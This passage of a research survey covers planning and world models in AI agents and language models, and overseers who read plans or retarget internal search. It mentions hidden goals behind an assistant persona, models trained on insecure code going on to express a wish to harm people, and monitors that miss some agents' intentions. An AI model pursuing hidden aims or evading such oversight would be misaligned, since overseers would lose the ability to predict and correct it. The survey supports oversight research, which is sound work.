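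The by-product account fits the large Qwen and Llama models well. The line break attends to the rhyme word and picks up information about its sound, but the model doesn't rely on that copy. Ma and Rui call this possibility passive accumulation. A successful probe at the line break is therefore poor evidence that the model has planned anything there. These models may still plan, because a model could shape its words toward the rhyme while reading the sound from the rhyme word each time.

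The finding about Gemma-3-27B has some independent support. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in this model and in Gemma2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In both models, steering there affected the words before the rhyme about as much as steering at the last word did. This matters because Ma and Rui measured only which rhyme came out, so their results bear on the forward condition but not the backward one. They also caution that inserted information might influence a model even if the model doesn't normally read it from that position.

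### A claimed replication in small models

Surprisingly, Jacopin originally claimed to have replicated the Claude result in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He used transcoder features to suppress one rhyme and insert a word with a different one. One prompt was a four-line poem that broke off at "And found a hidden passage", after a third line ending in "about". Inserting "around" at most positions left its probability at about 1 in 20 million, but inserting it at the last position raised that to 46%. In Gemma, the last position was the most effective in 95 of 136 tests.

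The last position is immediately before the rhyming word, not at the line break. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin corrects the original claim. He says that the newline has no causal effect in these models, and that the result replicates only the pattern of one sensitive position, not its location. His corrected finding agrees with that of Ma and Rui, who also found nothing at the line break in small models.

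The experiment doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning either. The model writes the inserted word next, so there are no words in between for a plan to influence. Jacopin had also selected features whose output points towards particular words, so it is not very surprising that turning up a feature for "around" just before the model writes a word makes "around" more likely.

A second disagreement is about methods. Jacopin tried six other ways of redirecting the rhyme, including steering with average differences and patching, and all failed. He first concluded that transcoders were necessary, but now limits this claim to the methods he tested. Maar and colleagues succeeded with average differences in models as small as 1 billion parameters. The most likely explanation is that they steered at the last word of the first line, while Jacopin intervened just before the rhyme. His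 test was also harder to pass because it required a particular word rather than any word with the right sound.

Jacopin found a pattern he calls "prolepsis", in which a network settles on an answer in its early layers and no later layer corrects it. "Early" refers to the order of layers, not words, so a model could settle on its next word in an early layer without representing anything about the word after that. Jacopin also suggests that a network needs more than 16 layers to sustain such a commitment, but he presents this as a hypothesis because the two models he compared differ in training data and design as well as depth.

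### Holding a target without comparing outcomes

The strongest results show that a model can represent a word it hasn't written yet and choose other words to suit it. A planner with a simulator would also predict the lines that "rabbit" and "habit" lead to, and compare those lines to choose a word.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidates active at the line break, and suppressing one made the other more likely. If something in the network weighed them against each other, this was deliberation in Sourbut's broad sense. But the network could have compared the words themselves rather than the sentences they would lead to. "Rabbit" fits a line about a carrot, and a network can learn that association without predicting a sentence. Producing the words before the rhyme doesn't require a simulator either. A stored rule that makes "like a" more probable when "rabbit" is the target would have the same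 effect, just as "an" becomes more probable when "accountant" is the target.

The evidence from Sokoban goes further, because the DRC network at least erases part of a route that runs into an obstacle. Nobody has reported a language model that drafts a line in its activations, detects that the line doesn't work and abandons the target word.

Researchers could edit a predicted result to test whether a model compares outcomes, but they would need a couplet with two candidate rhyme words active in the model and some internal sign of how well each would complete the line. If they made "rabbit" appear to complete it badly, without changing the "rabbit" features themselves, a model that compares outcomes should switch to "habit", while one that only holds a target should keep "rabbit".

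Researchers have so far found what looks more like a collection of separate skills than a general planner. In Gemma2-9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions, even though steering at the question mark changes both the answer and the article before it. Hanna and Ameisen also think that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in training and easy to learn, such as "an" before a vowel.

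They suggest that ordinary training does little to push models further. During training, a model predicts each word of an existing text. If it would have predicted "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this correction, so it may encourage more planning. The evidence is mixed. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models with further training to follow instructions. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, such training helped with "is" and "are" but slightly hurt with "a" and "an".

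Hanna and Ameisen expect latent planning to increase with size, which would matter to people who monitor models by reading their output. Their results fit this, since larger Qwen3 models did better on nearly every test. But size alone is evidently not enough to make a model use the line break, because Gemma-3-27B uses it and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Ma and Rui don't establish which feature of Gemma's design or training explains the difference.

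## Language models as simulators, and reasoning written out as text

When a language model prepares a rhyme, any planning is hidden in its activations. Language models also write plans and forecasts in ordinary words. Researchers have called the same model a planner, a simulator or both, and "simulator" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

A simulator is the part of an agent that a planner queries. A language model can serve as one if the state and the action are in words. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's command, in seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and command-line terminals.

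In the other sense of "simulator", a language model simulates whoever is writing. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) hypothesises that a model that learns to predict text will, if training optimises it strongly enough, simulate the causal processes that produced the text. For example, modelling what each person in an argument believes and wants helps to predict the next line. The pseudonymous writer janus set out this view in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles in 2023. On this view, the model continues a text without anyone having to query it with an action, and the continuation may include someone with a plan.

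Simulating a puzzle and simulating the person playing it can require different predictions. Suppose a story describes a beginner playing Sokoban who is about to push a box. A simulator of the puzzle should predict that pushing the box into the corner would leave it stuck, but a simulator of the beginner may have to predict that he pushes it there anyway.

### Where the planner would be

Bereska and Gavves take from janus the hypothesis that a predictive model can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill. For example, a network might write a workable escape plan when continuing a story about a prisoner, and a plan to keep the prisoner in when the prompt is about the guard. Its output need not benefit the characters it simulates. It will give a hero enemies because stories usually contain them, even though they are bad for the hero.

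*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to chatbots. It proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training on text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. Anthropic's shorter version, *Persona selection model*, describes the Assistant before this later training as pure roleplay.

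Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency, and contrast two pictures. In the "operating system" picture, the network is a simulation engine that only produces what the Assistant would probably do, so any planner with goals is in the character. In the "masked shoggoth" picture, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to achieve them. The planner would then be in the network and would use the network's skill at predicting characters as a tool.

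If the planner is in the character, its goal should change when the character changes, whereas if it is in the network, some goal should persist whichever character is speaking. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* points to an experiment by Marks and colleagues that complicates this test. On one interpretation, Claude's persona steers a text towards the outcome it prefers even in passages that the Assistant isn't writing. If so, a goal that persists outside the Assistant's replies could still be the Assistant's.

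A character can also influence the simulator through the text. Dumas repeats an anecdote from janus about stories written by models that had only been pre-trained. A character introduces a magic book, declares that whatever it contains will affect the story, and writes in it. The words become part of the model's input, so they do affect what the model writes next.

Locating the plan in either place does not show how it was produced. The network may have predicted the outcomes of several escape routes and given the prisoner the best one. Or it may have reproduced a pattern common in prison stories without comparing any routes, in which case the prisoner's plan is an amortised response.

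### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own outputs, so it can favour an action that no likely author would have taken. Bereska and Gavves treat reinforcement learning as a second route to agency, alongside simulated characters, because it can turn a predictor into an agent with specific goals.

Marks and colleagues think that the basic picture survives. In a simple version of their account, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

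P(y|x) = Σ P(c|x) · P(y|x,c)

where the sum runs over the characters c that the Assistant might be. This has the same form as Self-AIXI's mixture of policies. Training on a reply gives more weight to the characters who would be likely to write it.

For example, suppose the model gives 90% weight to a careful programmer, who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and 10% to a malicious one, who writes it half the time. After one insecure answer, the malicious programmer's weight rises to 0.05/0.059, or about 85%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what happened when models were trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests: they went on to express a desire to harm people. If the prompt asks for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the weights hardly change. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the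 wider effect.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside networks. When researchers inject features that are active on text where people show traits such as sarcasm, the Assistant shows those traits too. This is good evidence that the model represents the Assistant in the same terms as other characters, but weaker evidence about where planning happens, since a planner in the network could also use those representations.

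The opposing argument concerns the scale of reinforcement learning. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model* asks how anyone would notice agency outside the persona if it emerged, and considers this especially important as reinforcement learning comes to use more compute than pre-training. The commenter cites *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario in which this training distorts the existing persona rather than switching to another. A distorted Assistant might keep its familiar manner while choosing actions by methods that no human author uses, and evidence about tone and character traits can't rule this out. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

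### A planner hidden in the world model

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a related distinction for a different kind of system, an agent that engineers would build from a world model, a planner and a critic that judges how desirable a plan is. Such an agent could do harm even if every part worked as designed. The world model predicts accurately, the planner finds a plan that the critic rates highly, and the agent carries it out even though it is disastrous for people. Byrnes considers this the central unsolved problem. A more exotic possibility is that the world model, which is only supposed to predict, contains a complete planner with aims of its own.

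Byrnes thinks this second failure is unlikely. Programmers would design the world model to search among plausible models of the world, and that search would not work well across all possible programs. A hidden planner would also need its own rollouts, value estimates and ways of learning. Finding these by searching through arbitrary programs would be extremely inefficient when the programmers have already built them elsewhere in the agent. He adds that the problem would be easy to mitigate if it arose.

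In an online exchange, a commenter replied that the planner needn't arise as a separate program. The world model also learns about the agent, and it may form beliefs about the agent's goals and how well a plan would serve them. If these predictions are more reliable than the critic's own estimates, the critic learns to follow them. Eventually the critic only passes on the world model's predictions, and the agent pursues goals stored as beliefs in the world model.

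Byrnes agrees that the critic is simple, and compares it to a table that adds up good and bad associations for each part of a thought. But he thinks it still determines what the agent does. In his example, someone considers picking the lock on a cabinet to eat the candy inside. The world model predicts whether this would get him the candy, and the critic determines whether he wants it. Thoughts about his own goals gain or lose appeal in the same way, through past rewards. The commenter accepts that bad results would reduce the critic's trust, but worries about situations unlike those in training, where this correction has not happened yet.

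Byrnes's argument about efficiency is harder to apply to language models. Pre-training doesn't supply a separate planner, and much of the training text comes from people who were planning something, so learning to imitate planning could improve prediction. But the resulting planner would be a character that the model is supposed to predict. It would become a hidden planner of the kind Byrnes describes only if it pursued its own aims through the model's other predictions. The usefulness of simulating characters is not evidence that it would do so.

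### One text with a planner, a simulator and an actor

SiRA, the web agent described earlier, used separate prompts to give one language model several roles. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, by some of the same researchers, presents SR²AM, which trains a model to perform these roles within a single chain of thought. At each turn, a configurator stage decides whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. If it calls for a plan, the model writes a summary of the present state, a proposed action, the state it predicts will follow, and perhaps further actions and states. An actor stage then reasons freely and either answers or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a Python program.

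To make training data for the main version, the team collected records of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solving problems. An annotator model then added plans to the records. The annotator had access to each whole record, so its "predictions" could draw on what had happened later. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,787 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning to train it further. The rewards depended on correct answers and the required format, not on whether predicted states were accurate.

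Across 11 tests of mathematics, science, table analysis and web research, the model answered 71.3% of questions correctly on its first attempt. MiroThinker, a model of similar size that reasons without this structure, scored 74.2% but used about twice as many reasoning tokens per task (11,295 compared with 5,518).

The team removed parts from the training data one at a time to see which mattered. The scores below are from 330 questions, each run three times.

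| Training data | Reasoning tokens | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full structure | 4,925 | 66.6% |
| No free-form reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8% |
| Plans as unstructured text | 4,602 | 65.2% |
| A plan at every turn | 5,451 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning | 3,844 | 65.3% |
| Full structure, then reinforcement learning | 5,414 | 72.8% |

Free-form reasoning was by far the most important part. Replacing the sequence of states and actions with unstructured text lowered the score by only 1.4 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The full structure also scored only 1.3 points more than DeepSeek's original reasoning while using 28% more tokens. The team takes the result as support for grounding plans in predicted states, but the evidence is weak. Unstructured text can still contain predictions, so the result isn't good evidence against simulation either.

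After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, an earlier 8-billion-parameter version of SR²AM scored 56.2%, compared with 47.6% for the same base model reasoning freely, and used 34.1% fewer tokens. But SR²AM had first learned from supervised examples of its structure, so the two models didn't start equal. A separate test gave both kinds of model supervised examples based on the actions of the same teacher, o4-mini, and the structured examples led by 1.2 to 3.5 points. Even in that test, GPT-4.1 had to invent the missing reasoning for the unstructured examples.

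In the 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning made plans longer without making them much more frequent. Plans of two or more steps rose from 5.3% to 14.9% of turns, and turns without a plan fell from 15.6% to 13.6%. Most turns therefore still had a one-step plan. Each plan describes a chosen course of action and its expected results. The format doesn't require the model to list rejected options, so a reader generally can't tell whether there were any.

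### Learning the form of a forecast

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, paid more attention to how good the predictions are. Before thinking and acting, their 2-billion-parameter model writes a short account of what it expects to happen if it follows its plan, a few keywords for the expected milestones, and its chance of success. They compare this last estimate to Q(s,a), but the model writes it in words instead of computing it in a separate part of the network.

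They found that a model can learn to write convincing forecasts without learning to predict, which they call the format-capability gap. To close it, they added a training stage before the usual fine-tuning. They inserted summaries of what happened later, along with another model's estimates of the chance of success, into 200 billion tokens of agent records. The comparison model trained on the same records without these additions. The table shows average scores on seven sets of search questions.

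| Earlier training | Writes forecasts? | After fine-tuning | After standard reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | No | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary records | Yes | 37.4 | 47.0 |
| Records with forecasts | No | 39.9 | 45.2 |
| Records with forecasts | Yes | 41.8 | 49.1 |

After fine-tuning, forecasts raised the score of the model trained on forecasts and slightly lowered that of the model trained on ordinary records, which fits the claimed gap. But the drop was only 0.8 points and became a gain after reinforcement learning. It also didn't appear in mathematics, where forecasts raised the average from 9.3 to 10.0.

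In the last two rows, the score after reinforcement learning was 3.9 points higher with written forecasts than without them. The forecasts may have guided the model's actions. The gap may also have arisen because a model used to writing forecasts did worse when later training removed them.

Zhang and colleagues then added rewards for the forecasts themselves. If q is the predicted chance of success and I is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the estimate is

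I − (q − I)²

A forecast of q = 80% earns a reward of 0.96 if the model succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. The average reward is highest when q equals the true chance of success, so exaggerating lowers it. Another reward depends on whether the predicted keywords appear in what happens next. The actions that follow a forecast also earn more when q is high. With these changes, the search score rose from 49.1 to 50.6, and the average score on three years of a mathematics competition rose from 28.4 to 29.5.

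The keyword reward has a weakness as a test of world modelling, because the model partly controls whether its forecasts come true. If it predicts that it will look up a writer's birthplace and then does so, the keyword may match even though the model has predicted only its own behaviour. The estimate of success also partly predicts the model's own behaviour, since it depends on how well the model will carry out the plan. Both are useful to a planner, but neither measures how well the model predicts the results of actions it doesn't take. Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim full counterfactual reasoning.

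*WMLLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to optimisation problems. The model must predict the results of a candidate solution before trying it, and its prediction error becomes part of the training signal. This check is more direct because the environment determines the result.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

A bad forecast can spoil a plan, so it helps to test agents with perfect forecasts. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that handle images and text an exact copy of their environment. At each step, an agent could act in the real environment or try an action in the copy and see the result. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban.

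| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

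Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its performance fell the most. GPT-5 gained 12 points on the frozen lake task and went from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but hardly improved overall. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, performance fell further.

Qian and colleagues attribute most failures to the way agents used the results. Some agents repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. Others dismissed a simulated result and became more confident in their original mistake. In a separate set of questions about images, agents often used a video model only to confirm one guess. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several hypotheses and choosing the one that best fits the evidence, which would make the agent deliberate.

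Agents that used the simulator more often in a task were also less likely to succeed. The extra queries didn't necessarily cause the failures, since agents may query more when a task is hard. The procedure may also explain part of the difference, because Qian and colleagues count a simulated step towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates has fewer real moves left.

None of the nine models had been trained to use this tool, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Thinker, the game-playing agent described earlier, learned to use its simulator through reinforcement learning and became much better at Sokoban. Qian and colleagues recommend training models to use the tool, with rewards for useful queries and penalties for repetitive ones.

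Other systems avoid the problem by taking the decision to simulate away from the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that WMA, a web agent that follows the propose–simulate–score pattern, competes with tree-search agents at a much lower cost. *Seer* (2026) does something similar for research agents without changing their weights. A simulator predicts the response to each candidate tool call, and an evaluator compares the candidates before the agent makes a real call. These designs are consistent with the poor results from optional or compulsory simulation, because requiring an agent to query a simulator is different from requiring it to propose several actions and compare the simulator's predictions.

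*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that simulation is also the wrong interface for some decisions. A driver about to change lanes needs to know whether there is a car in the blind spot now, but a simulator might sample a future in which the blind spot is empty and the manoeuvre is safe. The paper proposes a world model that also estimates the present state, so that the agent can find out what it doesn't know before acting.

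### When written simulation is simulation

A paragraph headed "predicted state" simulates an action only if its content depends on that action and on how the environment works. It should be accurate for actions the model rejects as well as those it takes. SR²AM's designers say they haven't separately tested the accuracy of its predictions. Zhang and colleagues rewarded accuracy, but mainly for the course of action the model then followed.

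The choice must also depend on the prediction, which researchers can test here by editing the prediction in plain text. Suppose a model writes that one website will have the flight prices and another won't, and is about to open the first. Researchers could swap the two predictions, leave everything else alone, and let the model continue. If it opens the second site, the written predictions affect its choice. If it opens the first anyway, it may have settled on that site before it wrote them. Switching sites would not show that the original predictions were any good, since a model can follow a forecast that it made up.

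Another difficulty with using one network for every role is that the same error can affect each of them. If the model has wrongly learned that a website lists flight prices, it may propose visiting the site, predict that the prices will be there and rate the plan highly. The model also writes its prediction after the proposal, in the same text, and people mostly write down plans that they expect to work. A model trained on such text may predict success because that is how an author would continue.

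The two meanings of "simulator" conflict here. A planner needs a prediction of what would happen if the agent took the action, while a simulated author supplies what someone who had just proposed the action would say about it. A separate simulator that receives only the state and the action would avoid some of the proposer's bias, even if it were the same language model with a different prompt. Training on real outcomes can also reduce the bias, provided they include the outcomes of bad plans.

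## Predicting and redirecting an agent through its plans

If an agent plans before it acts, an overseer who can read the plan has time to stop it. An overseer could also run a copy of the agent in a simulator and watch what the copy does. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares the two methods on agents that play Sokoban.

### Reading the plan or running the agent

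To read an agent's inner state, the researchers trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's behaviour from what the agent had computed before moving. They studied four agents. The predictor received plans from MuZero and Thinker, which plan explicitly, and activations from DRC and IMPALA. DRC has no separate planner but seems to plan in its activations. IMPALA, a standard model-free agent, was the example of an agent that doesn't plan.

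To simulate an agent, one gives it the current board, uses a learned world model to predict the board that follows its chosen action, and repeats from there. Doing this in full with MuZero requires a new tree search at every imagined step. This procedure is the same as the simulated deliberation described earlier, except that an outside observer carries it out.

The forecasts for the next five steps covered either the agent's actions or events, which are facts about the state, such as the player entering a particular square. The explicit planners' plans were much more informative for prediction than the other agents' activations. DRC's activations may still contain a plan, but a predictor has to learn how to decode it, whereas MuZero's plan is already a list of moves. Even a perfectly legible plan may not be carried out, because MuZero starts a new search at every move and may choose different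 moves.

Chung and colleagues also tested three settings in which the world model was poor. Action forecasts based on plans held up better than those based on simulation, while the results for event forecasts were mixed. This is probably because errors build up in a simulation. If a world model gets each board right 95% of the time, it gets five in a row right only about 77% of the time, and after an error the copy of the agent responds to a board that the real agent will never see. A plan already contains the intended moves, but forecasting an event also requires a good model of what those moves will do.

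These early results come from one puzzle with a short horizon. The two agents with the most readable plans had planners that their designers gave them or trained them to use.

### What later work adds

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer agents, but several studies address parts of it. Bush and colleagues could decode DRC's planned routes but could barely predict its actions several steps ahead. They explain that the agent plans several routes at once and that it is usually unclear which one it will follow first. An overseer reading this plan would know where the boxes were going but not what the agent was about to do.

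In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read plans from a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through mazes described in text. They trained decoders on 3,000 runs to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at three tokens. The decoders output all ten moves at once, because a decoder that output them one at a time could predict later moves from earlier ones.

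The best decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations just after the written reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations just before it. The earlier activations were better for predicting longer sequences, but the decoder got the first five moves all correct in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes through a maze often continue in a straight line.

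In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) looked for harm instead of particular actions. They studied guard models, which check the behaviour of other AI systems. A linear readout of a guard model's activations could detect unsafe tool use even when the guard model's own verdicts were no better than chance. This supports reading inner states, but it isn't a forecast, because the readout is applied to a record that already contains the action.

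*SafetyDrift* (2026) forecasts safety violations without looking inside the agent. It describes the state of a run by how much data the agent has exposed, how powerful its tools have become and how reversible its actions are. It treats the run as a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. A safety violation is an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves. For example, if a run at some risk level has a 20% chance of a violation at each step, its chance of a violation within three steps is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This method can catch a series of individually reasonable steps that ends in a leak of customer data. But two agents with the same history get the same forecast, even if one is planning to send the data out and the other is about to delete it.

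Even unlimited data on an agent's past behaviour may not be enough to forecast what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works on its usual patients. Suppose the treatments are tablets, which help 40% of these patients, and injections, which help 60%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

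The AI's world model might imply that injections will help 80% of these new patients and tablets 20%, or that injections will help 40% and tablets 80%. Both models fit all the data about the usual patients, including how often each blood pressure goes with each outcome, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove conditions under which an observer can still rule out some choices. This is easier if the new condition was already common in the old data. Their result assumes that a world model guides the AI, and it gives overseers a reason to look for that model directly.

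### Replacing the target of a search

An overseer who finds a bad plan can block it, but the agent may then form another with the same aim. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes changing the aim itself. Overseers would find the network's internal search process and its internal concept for what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then rewire the search to target that concept.

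If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem that a trained network may pursue a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Someone would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The proposal works only if the network contains a search general enough to work for many different goals. No search found so far in a trained game-playing network is that general. DRC's search extends routes for boxes, and people have steered the agent by editing those routes, but nobody has shown that the agent could pursue an unrelated goal with the same weights.

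Even a search that people wrote can be hard to redirect. A commenter on Wentworth's post uses the chess engine Stockfish, whose search relies on specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win. They would be useless for a player who wanted to have as many pawns as possible. MuZero has the same difficulty. Its planner ranks moves using

r + γV

and replacing the reward r is not enough, because training fitted the value estimate V and the move probabilities to winning. The search would keep proposing winning moves and would misjudge every position where it stopped. Finding new shortcuts might take as much training as finding the old ones did.

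Wentworth replies that a network could generate shortcuts for a new goal by relaxing the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal, which helps guide a search to any square. In Sokoban, the distance from a box to its nearest target would also help guide the search, wherever the targets were. But the rule against pushing boxes into unmarked corners would hinder the search if the new goal was to trap a box. How far a search can be redirected therefore depends on what share of its shortcuts concern the environment in general rather than one goal.

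Wentworth also argues that people must have a search process that accepts new targets, because they take on arbitrary jobs, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books by Christmas. Language models accept new tasks too. This flexibility is good evidence for the as-if reading, but it doesn't show that there is a single internal search with a slot for the target. Another commenter expects AI systems to consider only a few plans, with most of their skill going into proposing good ones. If so, a new target would only change which plan is chosen from those the network had proposed for the old target.

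Wentworth suggests that a system without such a search may not be very dangerous anyway. Demski's argument about controllers, described earlier, is a reason to doubt this, since a system that steers without searching could still do serious harm.

### Whether the target is separate

The proposal also needs the network to represent its target separately, so that one can replace the target and leave the rest working. The best test of this used a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* because it had not learned the intended behaviour. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

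About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. At the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, this changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Raising one activation out of 32,768 could also redirect the mouse, which often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other, undiscovered ways of tracking the cheese. It was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from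 the route to the top right corner.

A target can therefore be separate enough to move by hand and still be only part of what drives the agent. The network has at least two goals. Three distances, such as how far the cheese is from the corner, predict which one it will follow with 82.4% accuracy, while always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. An overseer who replaced the cheese's location would leave the attraction to the corner in place. (The experiments also don't show that the network searches. A rule that moves the mouse towards whatever these channels mark might respond in the same way.)

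Language models can have competing goals too. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some mazes and asked GPT-OSS-20B only to reach the goal square. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. They suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Rewriting the target in the prompt, or wherever the network stores it, might not change that association.

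A change in behaviour also does not prove that someone has replaced an agent's target. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, describes an experiment that replaced a robot policy's internal representation of the future with one from a task with a different goal. The experiment changed the robot's commands but did not establish that they shifted usefully towards the other goal. The benchmark therefore measures whether the commands move the robot closer to the new target relative to the old one. Anyone testing Wentworth's proposal would need to do the same.

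### Whether people can write the target

Finally, people would have to express the target in terms the network uses. In the maze this is easy, because the target is a location and the channels are laid out like the maze. Wentworth expects that for more interesting targets, people would have to build a description from the network's concepts instead of finding a ready-made one. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He also thinks people would have to repeat the replacement throughout training, while the search was still forming.

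*The pointer resolution problem* objects that a network may have only a very fuzzy concept of what people care about. There is some evidence of fuzziness even for simple concepts. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the whole maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. The best probe identified up to about 76% of the squares, but it tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess for the goal was on average less than two squares off, even in 15 by 15 mazes. A linear probe scored only 39% where the best probe scored 76%, so the information doesn't seem to lie along simple directions that one could easily edit.

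Some of the blur may come from the probes, since the model usually reached the goal and could reread the maze in its prompt. But a target such as "what the user intends" has no true grid to check a probe against, so an overseer would find it hard to tell whether the model's concept is blurred or the probe is reading it poorly.

### What an extracted world model leaves out

Replacing the target helps only if the target caused the problem. An agent with a good target can still cause harm if it wrongly predicts what its actions will do, so an overseer needs to know what the agent expects.

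The theorem about extracting a world model from a competent agent's choices suggests one way to find out where a plan leads. Richens and colleagues describe extraction as a complement to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from an environment and a policy, and extraction recovers the environment from a policy and known goals. They hope overseers can use extracted models to check the safety of plans, especially where an agent understands its environment better than people do. For instance, an overseer could run a proposed plan through the model and see that it leads to a flooded basement.

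However, the theorem recovers the true environment, within some error, from agents that are good at achieving goals, and such agents can't be very wrong about the transitions that matter for those goals. An overseer looking for an agent's mistaken beliefs therefore needs the other version of the result, which recovers the agent's own model. That version assumes that the agent acts almost optimally by its own model, and the overseer would have to justify this assumption separately.

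Neither version shows what the agent wants. A robot trying to open a gate and one trying to keep it shut both need to know that pulling the lever opens the gate with probability 0.3. This difference in goals doesn't matter for the procedure, because the overseer sets the goals.

Inferring the goal from behaviour is much harder, even for someone who knows the environment perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner p as a function that turns a reward function R into a policy:

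p(R) = π

The observer sees only the agent's policy π. If a planner and reward pair (p, R) fits π, so does (−p, −R), in which the agent has the opposite preferences and always picks the worst option by its own standards. A planner that ignores rewards and always follows π also fits, whatever preferences it is paired with. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because these pairs predict the same action everywhere.

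Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not pick out the sensible pair, because the opposite pair is about as simple and the trivial pairs are among the simplest of all. An observer also has to assume something about how rational the agent is. Their paper is about inferring human preferences, but the argument applies to any policy.

Observing an agent's behavior, for however long, can't show whether it picks the option it rates highest or ignores its ratings. Evidence from inside the agent could help. If researchers can find the agent's predicted results for several options and edit them, they can see which changes make it more likely to choose an option.

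### Wrong predictions and wrong goals

In the earlier choice, A yields 5 for certain and B yields 10 or nothing. The true chance of the 10 is 0.4, so B is worth 4 on average and a good agent picks A. Two agents pick B. One has a simulator that gives the 10 a probability of 0.6. The other predicts correctly, but its planner values the 10 as if it were 20, perhaps because training rewarded something that usually accompanied it.

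| Agent | Value it gives B | After correcting the probability | After correcting the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | 0.6 × 10 = 6, picks B | 4, picks A | 6, still picks B |
| Wrong payoff | 0.4 × 20 = 8, picks B | 8, still picks B | 4, picks A |

The two agents need different repairs. More accurate data about B would fix the first agent but leave the second unchanged. In general, a better simulator makes an agent with a bad goal better at achieving that goal.

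Changing the first agent's goal can also make it pick A, but this hides the false prediction and adds a false preference. If someone makes the agent value the payoff of 10 at only 8, it values B at 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and picks A. If it later meets a choice where the chance really is 0.6, B is worth 6, but the agent still values it at 4.8 and loses 1 on average by refusing it. Similarly, one could stop the second agent from choosing B by making its simulator predict failure, but any other plan that relied on that prediction would then go wrong.

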